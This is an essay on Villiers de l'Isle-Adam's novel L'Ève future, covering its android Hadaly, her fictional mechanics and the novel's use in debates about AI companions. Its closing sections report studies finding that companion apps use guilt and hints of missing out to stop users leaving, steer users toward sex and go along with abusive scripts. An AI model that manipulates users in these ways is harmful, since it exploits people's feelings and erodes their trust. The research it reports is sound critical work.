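# Tomorrow's Eve: Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's Android Hadaly and Artificial Companionship

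## The novel, its author and its story

*L'Ève future*, by Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, is an 1886 French novel about a man who gives up a living woman for a machine that looks like her. A fictional Thomas Edison builds the machine, Hadaly, for his friend Lord Ewald, a young Englishman who loves the beauty of a singer, Alicia Clary, but is disgusted by her mind. The book's English titles are *The Future Eve*, *Eve of the Future Eden* and *Tomorrow's Eve*. It is an early story about an android, a machine that looks and acts human, and people now cite it in arguments about AI companions, which are chatbots and robots used for friendship, romance or sex.

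### Villiers and his Edison

Villiers (1838–1889) came from an old Breton noble family with no money. His father spent large sums digging for the lost treasure of the Knights of Malta. An aunt supported Villiers in Paris until she died in 1871. He then gave boxing lessons and worked in a funeral parlour, because newspapers thought his fiction too eccentric to sell. In the memoir *Villiers de L'Isle-Adam*, a younger relative remembers forgetting to eat at the family table while his father told stories about "cousin Mathias", the name Villiers went by at home.

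Villiers was a devout if unorthodox Catholic and a royalist who ran unsuccessfully for parliament in 1881. He idolized Baudelaire and was a close friend of Stéphane Mallarmé. Critics count him among the Symbolists, French writers of the later nineteenth century who wanted poems and stories to suggest an ideal, unseen reality through images and had little patience for faithful descriptions of ordinary life.

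Villiers disliked materialism and the confidence that science would settle every question worth asking. Négovanovic-Didiot (2025), in *L'Ève future ou l'impossible quête*, traces the novel to 1877, when Villiers planned a short satire on the pride of scientists. He then expanded and revised it for almost ten years. On her reading, the target is positivism, the doctrine that only observation and science give knowledge, and the mock-technical explanations that fill the novel caricature it. Edison invented the phonograph, his machine for recording and replaying sound, in the same year that Villiers began the book, and the public soon came to see him as a wizard. An engineer with that reputation suited Villiers, who believed in miracles and distrusted engineers.

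Villiers defends his use of Edison as a character in an "Avis au lecteur", a notice to the reader at the front of the book. He writes that a legend has grown up around Edison, who is called names such as the "Sorcerer of Menlo Park", after the New Jersey village where he had his laboratory. Villiers argues that the hero of this legend belongs to literature even while the man is alive. He suggests that Goethe's *Faust* would have been just as legitimate if Doctor Faust, the scholar who bargains with the devil, had been Goethe's contemporary. The Edison of the novel is therefore the sorcerer, and his character, house, language and theories differ from those of "M. l'ingénieur Edison, notre contemporain" ("Mr. Edison the engineer, our contemporary"). Villiers repeats some of the legend himself when he credits Edison with the telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's invention.

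Villiers uses this freedom in the opening chapters. Edison sits smoking at dusk and laments that he came too late to record the great words and sounds of history, starting in Eden with "It is not good that man should be alone". He then talks himself out of his regret by reasoning that the mysterious sounds of the past owed their power to how the ancients heard them, so a recording would now hold only dead noise. He jokes that a single photograph of God would abolish atheism overnight, and the narrator interrupts to object that God appears to a mind only as far as its faith can summon him. The comedy is darker in the story of how Edison once tested a system for stopping trains. He had two full passenger trains sent at each other, and when several hundred people died he murmured, "Stupid bunglers!"

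The book is more than plain satire, though. Villiers dedicated it to dreamers and to mockers, and Rosi (2000), in *Hadaly / Idéal / Idole*, finds the sublime and the grotesque overlapping throughout, often so that a reader cannot tell which is meant. This ambiguity makes it risky to quote Edison's speeches as Villiers's own opinions.

### Publication and translation

The entry *Villiers de L'Isle-Adam* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has the fullest publication dates. The Paris daily *Le Gaulois* ran fourteen instalments between 4 and 18 September 1880 under the title *L'Ève nouvelle*. *L'Étoile française* took up the story on 14 December 1880 but did not finish it. *La Vie moderne* printed the first complete version between 18 July 1885 and 27 March 1886, and de Brunhoff published the book in 1886. Accounts that date the novel to 1880 refer to the abandoned serial.

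The first English version, by Florence Crewe-Jones, ran as a serial in the American pulp weekly *Argosy* in the winter of 1926–27. Sources give either 18 or 25 December 1926 as its start date. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates the last instalment to 22 January 1928, which must be an error for 1927, because *Argosy* issues carried Saturday dates and 22 January 1928 was a Sunday. The novel first appeared in English as a book in 1981, ninety-five years after the French book, when Marilyn Gaddis Rose published *Eve of the Future Eden*. Robert Martin Adams published his translation, *Tomorrow's Eve*, in 1982.

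### The story up to the pact

A telegram interrupts Edison's musings with news that Lord Ewald is in America and will call that evening. Years before, Ewald had found Edison dying of poverty on a road near Boston and saved him with a handful of gold. Edison believes he owes Ewald his life and his fame. Ewald is twenty-seven or twenty-eight, rich, strikingly handsome and clearly in despair. He tells Edison that he is suffering from his first love, and that people in his family rarely fall in love again.

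Ewald met Alicia Clary at Newcastle station, when the train to London was full. She came up to him but didn't dare ask for a seat in the compartment he had to himself, and he gave her one. She is about twenty, with a magnificent voice and the body of the *Venus Victrix*, as Villiers calls the armless Venus in the Louvre. She had left her family in Scotland after her fiancé seduced her and then dropped her for a richer match. Alicia is Ewald's mistress, though summaries often describe her as his fiancée, including the one in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Ewald says that he never had a fiancée. He had kept the finest room in his manor for the bride he might have met, so he measures Alicia against a wife he imagined long before, but he never proposes to marry her.

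Ewald finds Alicia unbearably sensible. When Edison asks whether she is stupid, Ewald says no, and adds that real simplicity would have been a treasure. She regards her voice as a way to earn a living, and not a very respectable one. She regrets the seduction as a bad bargain. Mountains oppress her, and she cannot follow the tune in Wagner. Ewald once took her to the Louvre without warning and placed her in front of the statue. "Look, ME!" she said, and added that she, however, had her arms and looked more distinguished. Afterwards she reasoned that if people spent so much on the statue, she ought to be a success. Ewald calls her a bourgeois goddess, and Edison jokes that she would be the feminine ideal for three quarters of modern humanity. Négovanovic-Didiot mistakenly applies this phrase to Hadaly.

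Everything the reader learns about Alicia in these chapters comes from Ewald, and Villiers shows how much Ewald adds. Ewald first recounts her past in his own elevated style, and Edison hears a certain dignity in it. When Ewald repeats the story in her words, Edison says that the two versions hardly seem to concern the same thing. Early in the affair, Ewald had even imagined that she was secretly proud and wounded, and pretended to be vulgar to test whether a man would love her enough to see through it. Edison compares this to grand opera. Ewald concedes that she had no such secret, but discovering this did not free him. He no longer desires her and wants only to look at her in silence. He would like to contemplate her dead, if death did not spoil her features. He has arranged for her to go on the stage in London, and has come to shake Edison's hand before killing himself that night.

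"Who will take this soul out of this body for me?" Ewald cries, and after some argument Edison says that he will. The second part of the novel is titled "The Pact", and their bargain has set terms. At 8.35 in the evening, Edison promises that in twenty-one days, at the same hour, Alicia will appear before Ewald transfigured, an ideal in place of a reality. He summons Hadaly, who is at this stage a veiled figure in silver armour. Her name, according to Edison, means "ideal" in Persian. He also gives Ewald a warm artificial arm to hold, and its hand returns his grip.

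Ewald objects that such a creature could only be an unfeeling doll, that it would always seem like a machine, and that to make it would be to tempt God. He also doubts that Alicia would agree to serve as the model. Edison replies that she must not know, because the work would be absurd if she did. He admits that he began at Ewald's first words of assent and has already sent a telegram to fetch her from the theatre in New York. Asked whether he himself would choose death or the experiment, Edison says that he would blow his brains out. Ewald still accepts. He gives his word to live for twenty-one days and not one more, and Edison promises to hand him the pistol if the experiment fails.

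Edison succeeds so well that Ewald mistakes the finished Hadaly for Alicia. Ewald decides to keep her after he learns the truth, but loses her in a fire at sea on the way home.

### The word "android"

Popular accounts often credit the novel with making the word "android" familiar. Villiers did not invent the word, though some of these accounts say he did. Merriam-Webster's entry for *android* traces the French *androïde* to a 1609 satire by the priest Antoine Fusi, and then to the librarian Gabriel Naudé, who in 1625 defended famous men against the charge of magic. Both were writing about the talking automaton that legend gave to the thirteenth-century philosopher Albertus Magnus, and neither treated the word as new.

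The word "android" was in English by 1657. *The Android of Albertus Magnus*, a post on the language blog Languagehat, traces it to a translation of Naudé from that year, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* entry, revised in 2022, now opens with the same passage. Some sources still give later dates. *The Surprising Origins of the Word 'Android'* (Tearle, 2026) gives 1728, when Ephraim Chambers put "androides" in his *Cyclopædia*, and Merriam-Webster dates the "first known use" to about 1736, although a note in the same entry quotes the 1657 book. An 1819 encyclopedia used the word for Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing automaton.

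Villiers was also not the first to use the word "android" in fiction. The article *Androids* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that Mark Drinkwater was the first, in an 1834 verse utopia where "androides" do all the heavy labour. Languagehat gives an earlier example, Pogorelsky's Russian tales *The Double* (1828), published fifty-eight years before *L'Ève future*. In one of the tales, a young count falls in love with a mathematician's beautiful daughter, who turns out to be clockwork, and in the discussion that follows a character mentions the "android" of Albertus Magnus.

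There is also little evidence for the milder claim that Villiers spread the word *android*, at least in English. His own term is *Andréide*, which Edison explains as "Imitation-Humaine", and English never adopted that spelling. The quotations in the revised *Oxford* entry run from 1835 to 1925 and include none from him, and the editors' first example of the science-fiction sense is from a 1936 story by Jack Williamson. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction leaves Villiers out of its history of androids and credits Edmond Hamilton's *Captain Future* stories with popularizing the distinction between android and robot. The dictionary site Quword dates the word's general popularity to about 1951. Crewe-Jones's translation appeared in an American pulp magazine a decade before Williamson's story, so some influence is possible, but none of these reference works traces any.

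Villiers changed what an android was more than he changed the word. The older androids opened doors, answered questions or played chess. Edison names Albertus and the eighteenth-century automaton-maker Vaucanson among his predecessors and dismisses their work as scarecrows that stank of wood and rancid oil. Hadaly is to have artificial flesh and to copy one particular living woman, and her purpose is to be loved. Villiers used his own spelling of the term, which comes from the Greek for "man", to name an artificial woman. The *Oxford* editors note that writers often distinguish androids from robots by their synthetic skin or flesh. Hadaly fits that description and predates their first example by fifty years. Under the stricter modern convention that an android is entirely organic, she would only partly qualify, because she has metal under her flesh.

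### Readers and reputation

Villiers's reputation was growing by the time the book came out, but he was still poor. Joris-Karl Huysmans had praised his work in *À rebours* (1884), a novel popular with the Decadents. Villiers's friend Léon Bloy, another Catholic writer, said that Villiers wrote most of *L'Ève future* lying on his belly on bare floorboards because the bailiffs had taken the furniture, though Bloy may have embellished the story. Négovanovic-Didiot records that readers called the novel misogynist when it first appeared, a charge that feminist critics later developed.

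His standing among the Symbolists rests equally on *Axël*, a play about a count who refuses to let reality spoil his dreams. The play gave Edmund Wilson the title of *Axel's Castle* (1931), his study of early modernist literature. Ewald, who wants a beautiful form without interruptions, resembles the count. Critics have admired the novel with reservations. According to the Laffont-Bompiani dictionary, quoted in the auction paper Gazette Drouot's notice of the first edition, it is among his best stories, but he failed to bring his Faustian creation to life. Rosi values it as a rewriting of the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue comes alive, in which Ewald supplies the sculptor's desire and Edison his workmanship. Villiers is open about his borrowings, and has Edison promise to give Hadaly the songs of Hoffmann's Antonia, the mysticism of Poe's Ligeia and the seductions of Wagner's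 Venus.

The novel has a secure place in science fiction, though critics sometimes overstate it. Négovanovic-Didiot reports that literary critics regard it as the first modern science-fiction narrative. That is hard to reconcile with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), which is also about an artificial human being and a maker who goes too far. Makers of science fiction have continued to read the novel. Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell 2: Innocence* opens with a line of Edison's, to the effect that if our gods and our hopes are now only scientific, our loves may as well be scientific too.

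## How Hadaly is built and how she talks

Edison shows Ewald the inside of the machine on the night of the pact, in a vault deep under the laboratory. Hadaly lies back on a porphyry table, Edison touches one of her rings, and her silver armour slowly opens. Ewald turns pale. Until then he could not quite believe that no woman was inside.

Edison divides Hadaly into four parts. The innermost, which he calls the "living system" or "the Soul", produces her voice, gestures, gait and balance. The armour holds this machinery in place. Artificial flesh with Alicia's shape and smell will cover the armour, and a skin with Alicia's complexion, hair, eyes, teeth and nails will cover the flesh.

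### The recorded voice

Hadaly's lungs are two gold phonographs, tilted towards each other in her chest. In the real phonograph of 1877, a voice made a stylus vibrate and dent a moving sheet of tinfoil, and a stylus running over the dents later reproduced the sound. Hadaly's phonographs play metal sheets in the same way and pass them to each other, much as printing presses pass paper. A single ribbon of tin holds seven hours of speech.

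Edison says that he paid the greatest poets, metaphysicians and novelists of the century a fortune to write Hadaly's words, which nobody will ever publish. He boasts that she therefore has Intelligence itself in place of *an* intelligence. Hadaly's voice is Alicia's. Alicia will recite these texts as an actress, without understanding them, and the phonographs will record her without her knowledge. Edison promises to copy her accent and intonation to within millionths of a vibration.

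A cylinder covered in tiny metal points, like the barrel of a barrel organ, sits below Hadaly's lungs. As it turns, the points work a comb attached to the wires that serve as her nerves, and she moves. The cylinder stores about seventy general movements. Edison thinks this is plenty, since by his count twenty-seven or twenty-eight are enough to make a rare personality. The same motion drives the cylinder and the phonographs, so her lips, eyes and hands move in time with her voice.

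Edison gives two figures for the length of the recordings. He says about twenty hours when he demonstrates the machine at the table, and sixty when he hands over the finished version in Book Six, where a dozen ribbons lie beside her in the coffin that serves as her travelling case. He may have recorded more in the meantime, or he may be counting the two further types of woman that he says she contains.

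### The objection about scripted conversation

Ewald points out that a scene needs a second speaker, and asks how Edison can know in advance what Ewald will say. Edison replies that Ewald can vary his lines as he pleases, provided the recorded answer still fits them. He argues that almost anything can answer anything, because conversation is approximate and so many words are vague.

Edison gives the example of a recording whose next word is "déjà!" ("already!"). Hadaly will say it in Alicia's soft, grave voice, with her eyes lost in Ewald's, and he must first say something to which the word is a beautiful reply. Edison does not supply the remark, but Ewald might say that the sun is coming up, that he must leave for London in the morning, or that the summer is over. "Already!" is a tender reply to all of them. Edison points out that the living Alicia would have said something sensible and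 spoiled the moment. Ewald will have to pay attention to the length of the recorded pauses, but he need not speak, because Hadaly's words will also work as replies to his silences.

Ewald has to do all the adapting. He realises that he would have to learn a part, and says he must refuse if this is a comedy to be played for ever. Edison answers that everyone acts, and that Ewald already hides his thoughts from Alicia out of politeness. When Ewald worries about monotony, Edison says that lovers want to hear the same two words again and again, just as people reread a book they love. When Ewald complains that Hadaly will never improvise a simple, natural remark, Edison replies that nobody improvises. He says that believers recite prayers other people composed, and that a barber of sixty who started at eighteen has spent more than fourteen years of his life telling customers that the weather is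 fine or nasty. Ewald gives in after Edison argues that every trade has a stock of a hundred phrases at most, so he may as well listen to better ones.

The sum about the barber is a joke, because fourteen years out of a forty-two-year career would mean talking about the weather for eight hours a day, every day of the year. At Edison's five minutes a customer, that is ninety-six customers a day. But greetings, condolences and endearments do consist largely of set phrases, and a listener who wants a reply to make sense will work hard to find sense in it.

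But the barber looks out of the window before he calls the weather "fine" or "nasty", whereas nothing Ewald says changes the next word on Hadaly's phonograph foil. If he asks whether she still loves him and the next word is "already!", the result is farce. She could not tell him which door she had left open or respond to news that arrived after the recording. A chatbot composes its answer after it receives the question, but all of Hadaly's answers are recorded beforehand. Ewald can avoid these failures only by learning the script, and then her replies can never surprise him. Prayer is also a poor parallel, because a worshipper who recites a fixed text does not suppose that God is reciting one too.

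Edison's example, "Already!", is also very convenient because it is vague enough to answer many remarks. The ribbons hold hours of poetry and metaphysics, and the more specific a line is, the fewer remarks it can answer. Edison later compares the possible combinations of her recordings to chess, but Ewald would have to direct both sides of the conversation.

Villiers seems to have noticed the problem. Right after the demonstration, Hadaly asks Ewald for alms for a widow, addresses him by name, and tells him who the widow is when he asks. Ewald protests that no phonograph could hold such precise answers in advance. He is right, because Sowana, the trance personality of Edison's helper Mrs Anderson, can speak through the machine. Until Hadaly is ready to leave the laboratory, two very fine wires run from her heels to some distant source of power. Edison then unscrews them and says that from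 now on only her rings and necklace will animate her. She says a few more words, lies down in her coffin and never wakes, so nobody in the novel has a conversation with the machine that Ewald is supposed to live with.

### Walking and balance

Edison explains her walk in much more detail than her conversation. A gold disc about the size of a dollar coin sits at the top of each thigh bone, and a crystal globe weighing about eight pounds rolls between the two discs along a steel track. When Ewald touches the correct ring, a slight jolt sends the globe onto one of the discs, for example the right one. The disc sinks, and a rod beneath it closes the circuit for the right leg. An electromagnet at the hip then straightens a folded steel bar, which extends the leg. Crossed wires in the torso tip her weight forward, and the foot comes down about forty centimetres ahead.

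As the foot lands, another set of magnets straightens the knee. This pushes the disc up by about three centimetres and tilts it, so the globe rolls across to the left disc and starts the left leg. Each step triggers the next until she has taken the number marked on the cylinder or Ewald touches another ring. Nothing in the design detects obstacles such as stairs or chairs. When Ewald later asks how she finds her way round them, Edison puts off the answer.

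Hadaly keeps her balance with mercury, which half fills a platinum vessel in each hip. Two steel tubes join the vessels. When she leans, mercury runs to the lower side, which by itself would make her fall faster. But the extra weight pushes that vessel down until its tip closes a circuit, and magnets drive the surplus mercury back to the other side. Edison compares the tubes to an acrobat's balancing pole. Similar channels along her back let her bend, lie down and pick flowers.

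Engineers would call this negative feedback, because the error triggers the correction. Steam engine governors had regulated speed this way for about a century. The geometry Edison adds is much less sound. He refers to the hypotenuse of a rectangle, although rectangles don't have one, and he places Hadaly's true centre of gravity outside her body, in the air beside her stationary leg.

### Rings, food and upkeep

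Hadaly's rings are her controls. If Ewald takes her right hand, brushes the amethyst on the index finger and says "Come, Hadaly", she gets up and comes. A ruby on the middle finger makes her walk, and a turquoise on the ring finger makes her sit. The pearls of her necklace have other functions, which a manual explains. The detached arm that Ewald held in the laboratory had returned his grip because he pressed a ring when he squeezed the hand. Edison recommends a vague and natural pressure on the rings, but admits that the tenderness only serves the illusion.

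Hadaly eats lozenges of zinc and tablets of potassium bichromate or lead peroxide once or twice a week, and drinks purified water with added salts. If she cannot find her food, Edison says, she faints, or rather dies, so that her lover can have the divine pleasure of reviving her with a battery. Her steel joints need a small spoonful of rose oil each month, which Ewald is to slip between her lips while she seems to sleep. The flask of oil will last more than a century. She bathes daily, after a pink pearl has sealed her against the water.

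Hadaly's dagger carries an electric charge strong enough to kill a stranger who tries to kiss her. Because she does not age, Ewald must blow her up with nitroglycerine when he is about to die.

### Copying Alicia

Edison tricks Alicia into modelling for Hadaly. Over supper he introduces himself as "Maître Thomas", a theatrical agent, and tells her that the best people now commission statues of themselves instead of portraits. He says she should pose naked, as Eve, and reinforces the suggestion with hypnosis. Alicia then comes to the laboratory day after day to sit for a decoy clay figure and to rehearse Hadaly's lines, which she thinks are from new plays. Hadaly stands hidden behind four large camera lenses.

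Sowana poses as a famous sculptor to take Alicia's measurements. Edison's team then models the artificial flesh on the armour, which takes at least seven days. They correct it by photosculpture, a real technique from the 1860s for making a statue from photographs taken all round the sitter. Edison claims accuracy to a tenth of a millimetre. Photographs taken in rapid succession capture Alicia's movements for the cylinder. Coloured light prints her complexion on the artificial skin, and a wigmaker in Washington copies her hair from a sample. Hadaly's eyes are glass, with a faint electric spark in a vacuum behind each pupil.

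At the sixth sitting Alicia is to breathe an anaesthetic without noticing it, so that a dentist can take casts of her teeth and tongue. Edison will tell her that she fainted. A doctor will then prescribe hot-air baths and collect her sweat, one part of the body at a time, to work out a chemical formula for her smell. Alicia agrees to a statue and an acting job, but not to anything else Edison does with her body and voice. By the end she has tired of the plays. She gives up the roles because she cannot memorise their unintelligible prose, and goes back to comic opera.

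### What the 1880s could have built

Lefeuvre (2021), in *Le discours scientifique dans L'Ève future*, accepts the novel's place among tales of scientific anticipation, since science is the basis of the story. Much of that science was real. Phonographs, barrel organs and electromagnets worked as Edison describes. Hadaly's meals are a joke based on real chemistry, because zinc, potassium bichromate and a plate of carbon were the ingredients of a common battery. Edison's claim that electroplating makes her recordings permanent also had a real counterpart. According to Feaster (2015), in *A Cultural History of the Edison Talking Doll Record*, an electrotyper named William Hollingshead was trying to duplicate phonograph recordings in 1878.

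The quantities in the novel are impossible. Hadaly's ribbon holds seven hours of speech, but in 1888, two years after the novel, an experimental cylinder for the real Edison's talking doll held one minute. A few lozenges a week could not keep a body that size permanently warm, let alone power its walks around a park.

Other parts are fantasy in technical language. Powdered iron in the flesh responds to the current and produces facial expressions, including the smile of the Mona Lisa. Hadaly can describe Alicia's dress while Alicia is still on a moving train, which Edison attributes to a "fluid" he cannot analyse. He tends to be most precise about the easier problems and to dismiss the rest as a matter of workmanship. When he finally offers to reveal what the skin is made of, Ewald says he would rather not know.

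### The doll that Edison sold

The real Edison had the idea of a talking doll before Villiers published any of the novel. Feaster quotes a note of 23 November 1877 in which dolls that speak, sing and cry come first in a list of uses for the phonograph. A contract of January 1878 limited such dolls to sixty words, whereas Hadaly has sixty hours of speech. The National Park Service's *How was the Edison Talking Doll marketed?* dates the first sales to 7 April 1890. Like Hadaly, the doll had its phonograph in its chest. According to the collectors' page *Edison Talking Doll*, the mechanism was seven inches tall, with a little horn pointing up at holes in the body.

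Each doll recited one nursery rhyme from a list of twelve. Because nobody could yet copy recordings reliably in bulk, young women sat in cubicles and spoke the rhymes into the machines over and over, for perhaps a couple of cents a record. Unlike Alicia, they knew what they were recording. Edison had tried men's voices first, including his own, but people found a gruff voice from a little girl doll comic or gruesome. The doll also lacked the lip movement that Hadaly's cylinder provides.

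The company's talking dolls supported one part of the fictional Edison's argument. The company chose familiar rhymes so that buyers who already knew the words would not have to strain to make them out. J. T. Spalding, a shareholder, admitted shortly before the launch that the dolls were hard to understand unless you knew what they were going to say. A shop in Washington hung the printed verses under the dolls' chins, but a reporter who went to listen still heard only "yah, yah, yah".

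A British critic raised a different objection, which also applies to Hadaly. A girl at play pretends her doll has been naughty and scolds it, which is hard to do with a doll that always has something to say for itself. Feaster thinks a doll with fewer words would have been a more versatile toy, and points out that older bellows-and-reed dolls had been saying "mama" and "papa" for decades. Unlike a whole nursery rhyme, those two words suit nearly any game, just as "already!" suits nearly any remark.

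Production stopped within about a month. In 1896 the dolls still in storage lost their phonographs and went on sale without voices.

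## What the novel is cited for in debates about AI companions

Few people who write about AI companions cite *L'Ève future*, and most who cite it are scholars in literary or cultural studies. They usually cite it as an early story of men building a woman to order. They are less interested in whether Hadaly works anything like a chatbot.

### Who cites it

Daniel Sutko, who studies digital media, makes the fullest comparison. In a 2019 article he compares the novel with the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Cortana, and with *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with Samantha, the voice of his operating system. He argues that a feminine character makes a new technology feel tame, and that the technology then makes the familiar roles of men and women look natural. Both stories date from a change in media, and in both the hero falls in love with the new technology.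 Villiers wrote as machines were beginning to record sound and movement directly, and Jonze made his film as computers were taking over the functions of those machines.

Sutko divides his argument under three headings. "Docile labour" covers the caring and clerical work that people expect of a feminine machine. In *Theorizing Femininity in AI*, a summary of the article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Royer (2021) quotes Sutko's description of the ideal assistant as "helpful but not willful, smart but not overly so". Under "replaceable embodiment", Sutko argues that both stories reduce having a body to a state of mind. Under "artificial intelligence", he points out that both stories repeat an old cliché about women by making the machine's inner life a mystery, even though somebody built it to please.

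Some of these headings fit Hadaly better than others. She doesn't manage appointments or run errands. Her only labour is affection, which makes her closer to a companion app than to Siri. The second heading fits Samantha, who has no body, better than Hadaly, whose body matters most because it is the part of Alicia that Ewald wants to keep. Hadaly speaks recorded lines, so she has no artificial intelligence in the modern sense.

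Fryxell (2021), in *Artificial Eve*, argues more broadly that images of artificial women since the nineteenth century underlie how people now deal with AI built for limited tasks. The paper opens with the robot Maria from Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* and with Sophia, a talking robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017. Hadaly is forty years older than Maria and extends the pattern further back. But it is harder to show that an earlier artificial woman influenced the engineers who made a later one than to show that the two look alike.

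The literary scholar Wendy Nielsen reads Hadaly as a sex robot and as a fantasy of male control over reproduction. The novel supports the reading about reproduction well, since two men make a new Eve and no mother takes part. The sex robot reading fits less well, because Ewald no longer desires even Alicia.

Recent French studies mostly keep to literary questions. Négovanovic-Didiot reads the making of Hadaly as a materialist's version of salvation. Thorel's *Conversation à Menlo Park* (2025) connects the talking automaton with Mallarmé's ideas about language. On this reading, once no God guarantees what words mean, meaning arises in the silences between them and depends entirely on interpretation. That explains well why a recorded "already!" could move Ewald, and it would also explain some of a chatbot's appeal.

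Writers on companion apps tend to cite other precursors. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Lovotics* (2025), a history of AI companionship, covers Pygmalion, Shaw's play of that name, the 1966 chatbot ELIZA and *Her*, but omits Villiers. In AI ethics, the novel seems to be known mainly through Sutko's work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) reprints Royer's summary, including its mistaken description of Alicia as Ewald's wife.

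### The charge of misogyny

Royer calls the novel misogynistic in passing. Feminist critics have argued the point at length, and Tara Isabella Burton's essay in the magazine Strange Horizons sets out both their case and a reply to it. Asti Hustvedt argues that late nineteenth-century French medicine treated femininity as an illness. Jennifer Forrest describes doctors with artistic ambitions who helped pass off myths about women as scientific observation. Marie Lathers recalls the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot, who exhibited his mostly female patients to male spectators.

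Edison treats Alicia in the same spirit. He announces that he will steal her existence. When Ewald dislikes the idea of controlling Hadaly by pressing her rings, Edison answers that living women have rings to press too. Ewald's wishes and Edison's refinements define the ideal woman, and nobody asks Alicia what she would like in a man.

Some critics reply that Villiers makes the inventors fail. Jutta Fortin argues that mechanization does not work as a means of control in his fantastic fiction. Burton adds that Sowana gives Hadaly a soul by a process outside Edison's control, and that the shipwreck is an ironic answer to Edison's remark that Ewald could always drown her. Mattiussi, in *L'Ève future de Villiers de l'Isle-Adam*, likewise gives the last word to Sowana. Burton says that Ewald dies at sea with Hadaly, but in the novel he survives and sends Edison a telegram.

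Ewald's telegram weakens the reply, because he writes that he is inconsolable for Hadaly alone, though Alicia has died in the same disaster. By his own standard, the experiment worked until a fire ended it. Villiers punishes the men for their presumption but restores nothing they took from Alicia. Burton concedes that having a savage feminine Nature defeat rational men leaves the old opposition between the sexes in place. The ending is good evidence that Villiers did not endorse Edison's project, but it does little to improve the portrait of Alicia. A critic of today's companion apps can use Edison as a warning in either case.

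### The factory of ideals

In Book Five, chapter VI, Edison tells Ewald that only the first android was difficult to make. Now that he has the general formula, workmen can do the rest. He predicts that they will soon produce thousands, and that the first industrialist to come along will open a "manufacture d'idéals", a factory of ideals. Much of the humor comes from the plural, since an ideal ought to be the one perfect thing.

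This is a remarkably good forecast of the trade. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that AI companion platforms receive as many as 90 million visits a month from the UK alone, and that small teams or solo developers run some of them. In *How Deep is Your Love*, Čupková, Masure and Pandelakis (2026) tested eleven services from a list of 51 over five days in January 2025, posing as people looking for sex, for casual chat that might lead to romance, or for care. Subscriptions on the market ran from $5 to $44 a month. Customers either picked a partner from a gallery or built one from menus, some of which included options for ethnicity and buttock size.

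Makers of physical dolls offer buyers the same kind of choice, as Julie Wosk shows in the chapter *A New Breed of Sex Robots and Sex Dolls*. The Californian company Abyss Creations introduced its RealDolls in 1997, and buyers could specify height, eye colour and even elf ears. In 2018 a subsidiary added an app that let customers give a virtual woman ten personality traits from a list of sixteen. The company later dropped "imaginative", "insecure" and "annoying" from the list, then restored "insecure". Wosk suggests that this trait let customers feel strong and reassuring. Her explanation is a guess about motives, but the edits show that the company decided which ideals to offer.

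Hadaly, however, copies one particular woman, Alicia, so a factory using Edison's method would need a different woman to copy for each android. The apps instead combine stock features from a menu, and the results vary less than they appear to. Čupková and colleagues found that even the robots and aliens on offer mostly had conventionally beautiful Western features.

Edison's factory would also have served only men. Much of the trade still assumes a male customer. In 2022, 80 per cent of RealDoll users identified as male, and when a tester reached the message limit on an app that advertised boyfriends, the paid upgrade offered "up to 25 girlfriends". But most members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with 33,000 members in October 2025, say they are women. According to the Institute of Network Cultures, many of them find an AI partner more caring and consistent than the men they have dated,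 and some feel safer with one. The criticism that Hadaly embodies male wishes therefore does not apply to all AI companions, but the broader criticism that only the customer's wishes count still does.

### Recorded and generated speech

Ewald has to fit his remarks to Hadaly's recordings, whereas chatbots mostly adapt to their users. Čupková and colleagues describe chatbots as "ultimate people pleasers". A character on one app would discuss consent and boundaries for as long as the tester liked, but the team found that chatbots would usually go along with a script of abuse too. A user today has more reason to worry about a partner who agrees with everything than about the monotony Ewald feared in Hadaly.

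The product that speaks most like Hadaly is Roxxxy, a talking sex doll demonstrated in 2010 by Douglas Hines, the founder of a New Jersey company called TrueCompanion. Roxxxy used speech recognition to select lines that voice actors had recorded, and the tastes it expressed matched its owner's, such as a liking for Porsches. Unlike Hadaly, it could choose a line in response to a question, but it never went into production.

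Apps that generate their speech can still behave in partly scripted ways. Several steered the three testers towards sex whatever they asked for, and a therapist character answered one request for a selfie with a nude. Pictures often contradicted the conversation, as when a character who was supposedly at home sent a photograph taken outdoors. The apps also sent one reply to each message, whereas people texting interrupt each other, send three lines in a row or take hours to reply.

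Users adapt to machines too. Sutko, quoted by Royer, says Siri trained him to enunciate and to ask only certain kinds of questions in a particular way. Ewald faces the same demand with Hadaly. This parallel is closer than the one between Hadaly's intelligence and Siri's, and it holds whether the machine is masculine or feminine.

### A private gift and a company's product

Edison gives Hadaly to Ewald to repay a debt. Ewald could lose her to fire or neglect, but once she leaves the laboratory, Edison can no longer control or revise her. Her recordings will play the same words in twenty years as on the first night.

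The company that runs a companion app can change how the companion behaves. Luka released Replika in 2017, and many customers came to treat their chatbots as partners. Early in 2023, after press reports of chatbots harassing users and action by the Italian authorities, the company added filters without warning. Replikas that had been affectionate for years would no longer even describe holding hands. Users mourned them as they would after a breakup, and said the filtered versions felt like different characters. Luka later restored the old behaviour for existing customers.

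OpenAI caused a similar upset on 7 August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people used for romance, with the less warm GPT-5. It brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within two days, but began to route sensitive conversations to the new model, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some users now back up their conversations or move their partners to other services. Running a model on their own computers would come closer to Ewald's kind of ownership, including the work of maintaining it.

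Sutko takes from *Her* the idea that machines that outgrow people are more likely to abandon them than to destroy or enslave them. Samantha leaves her lover in the film, but users of Replika and GPT-4o lost their partners because companies changed the products.

Unlike Edison, a company that earns money from attention also has a motive to keep users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps replied to 1,200 farewells. Nearly two in five replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times, and curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. Hadaly cannot do this because her mechanism does not register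 that Ewald is leaving.

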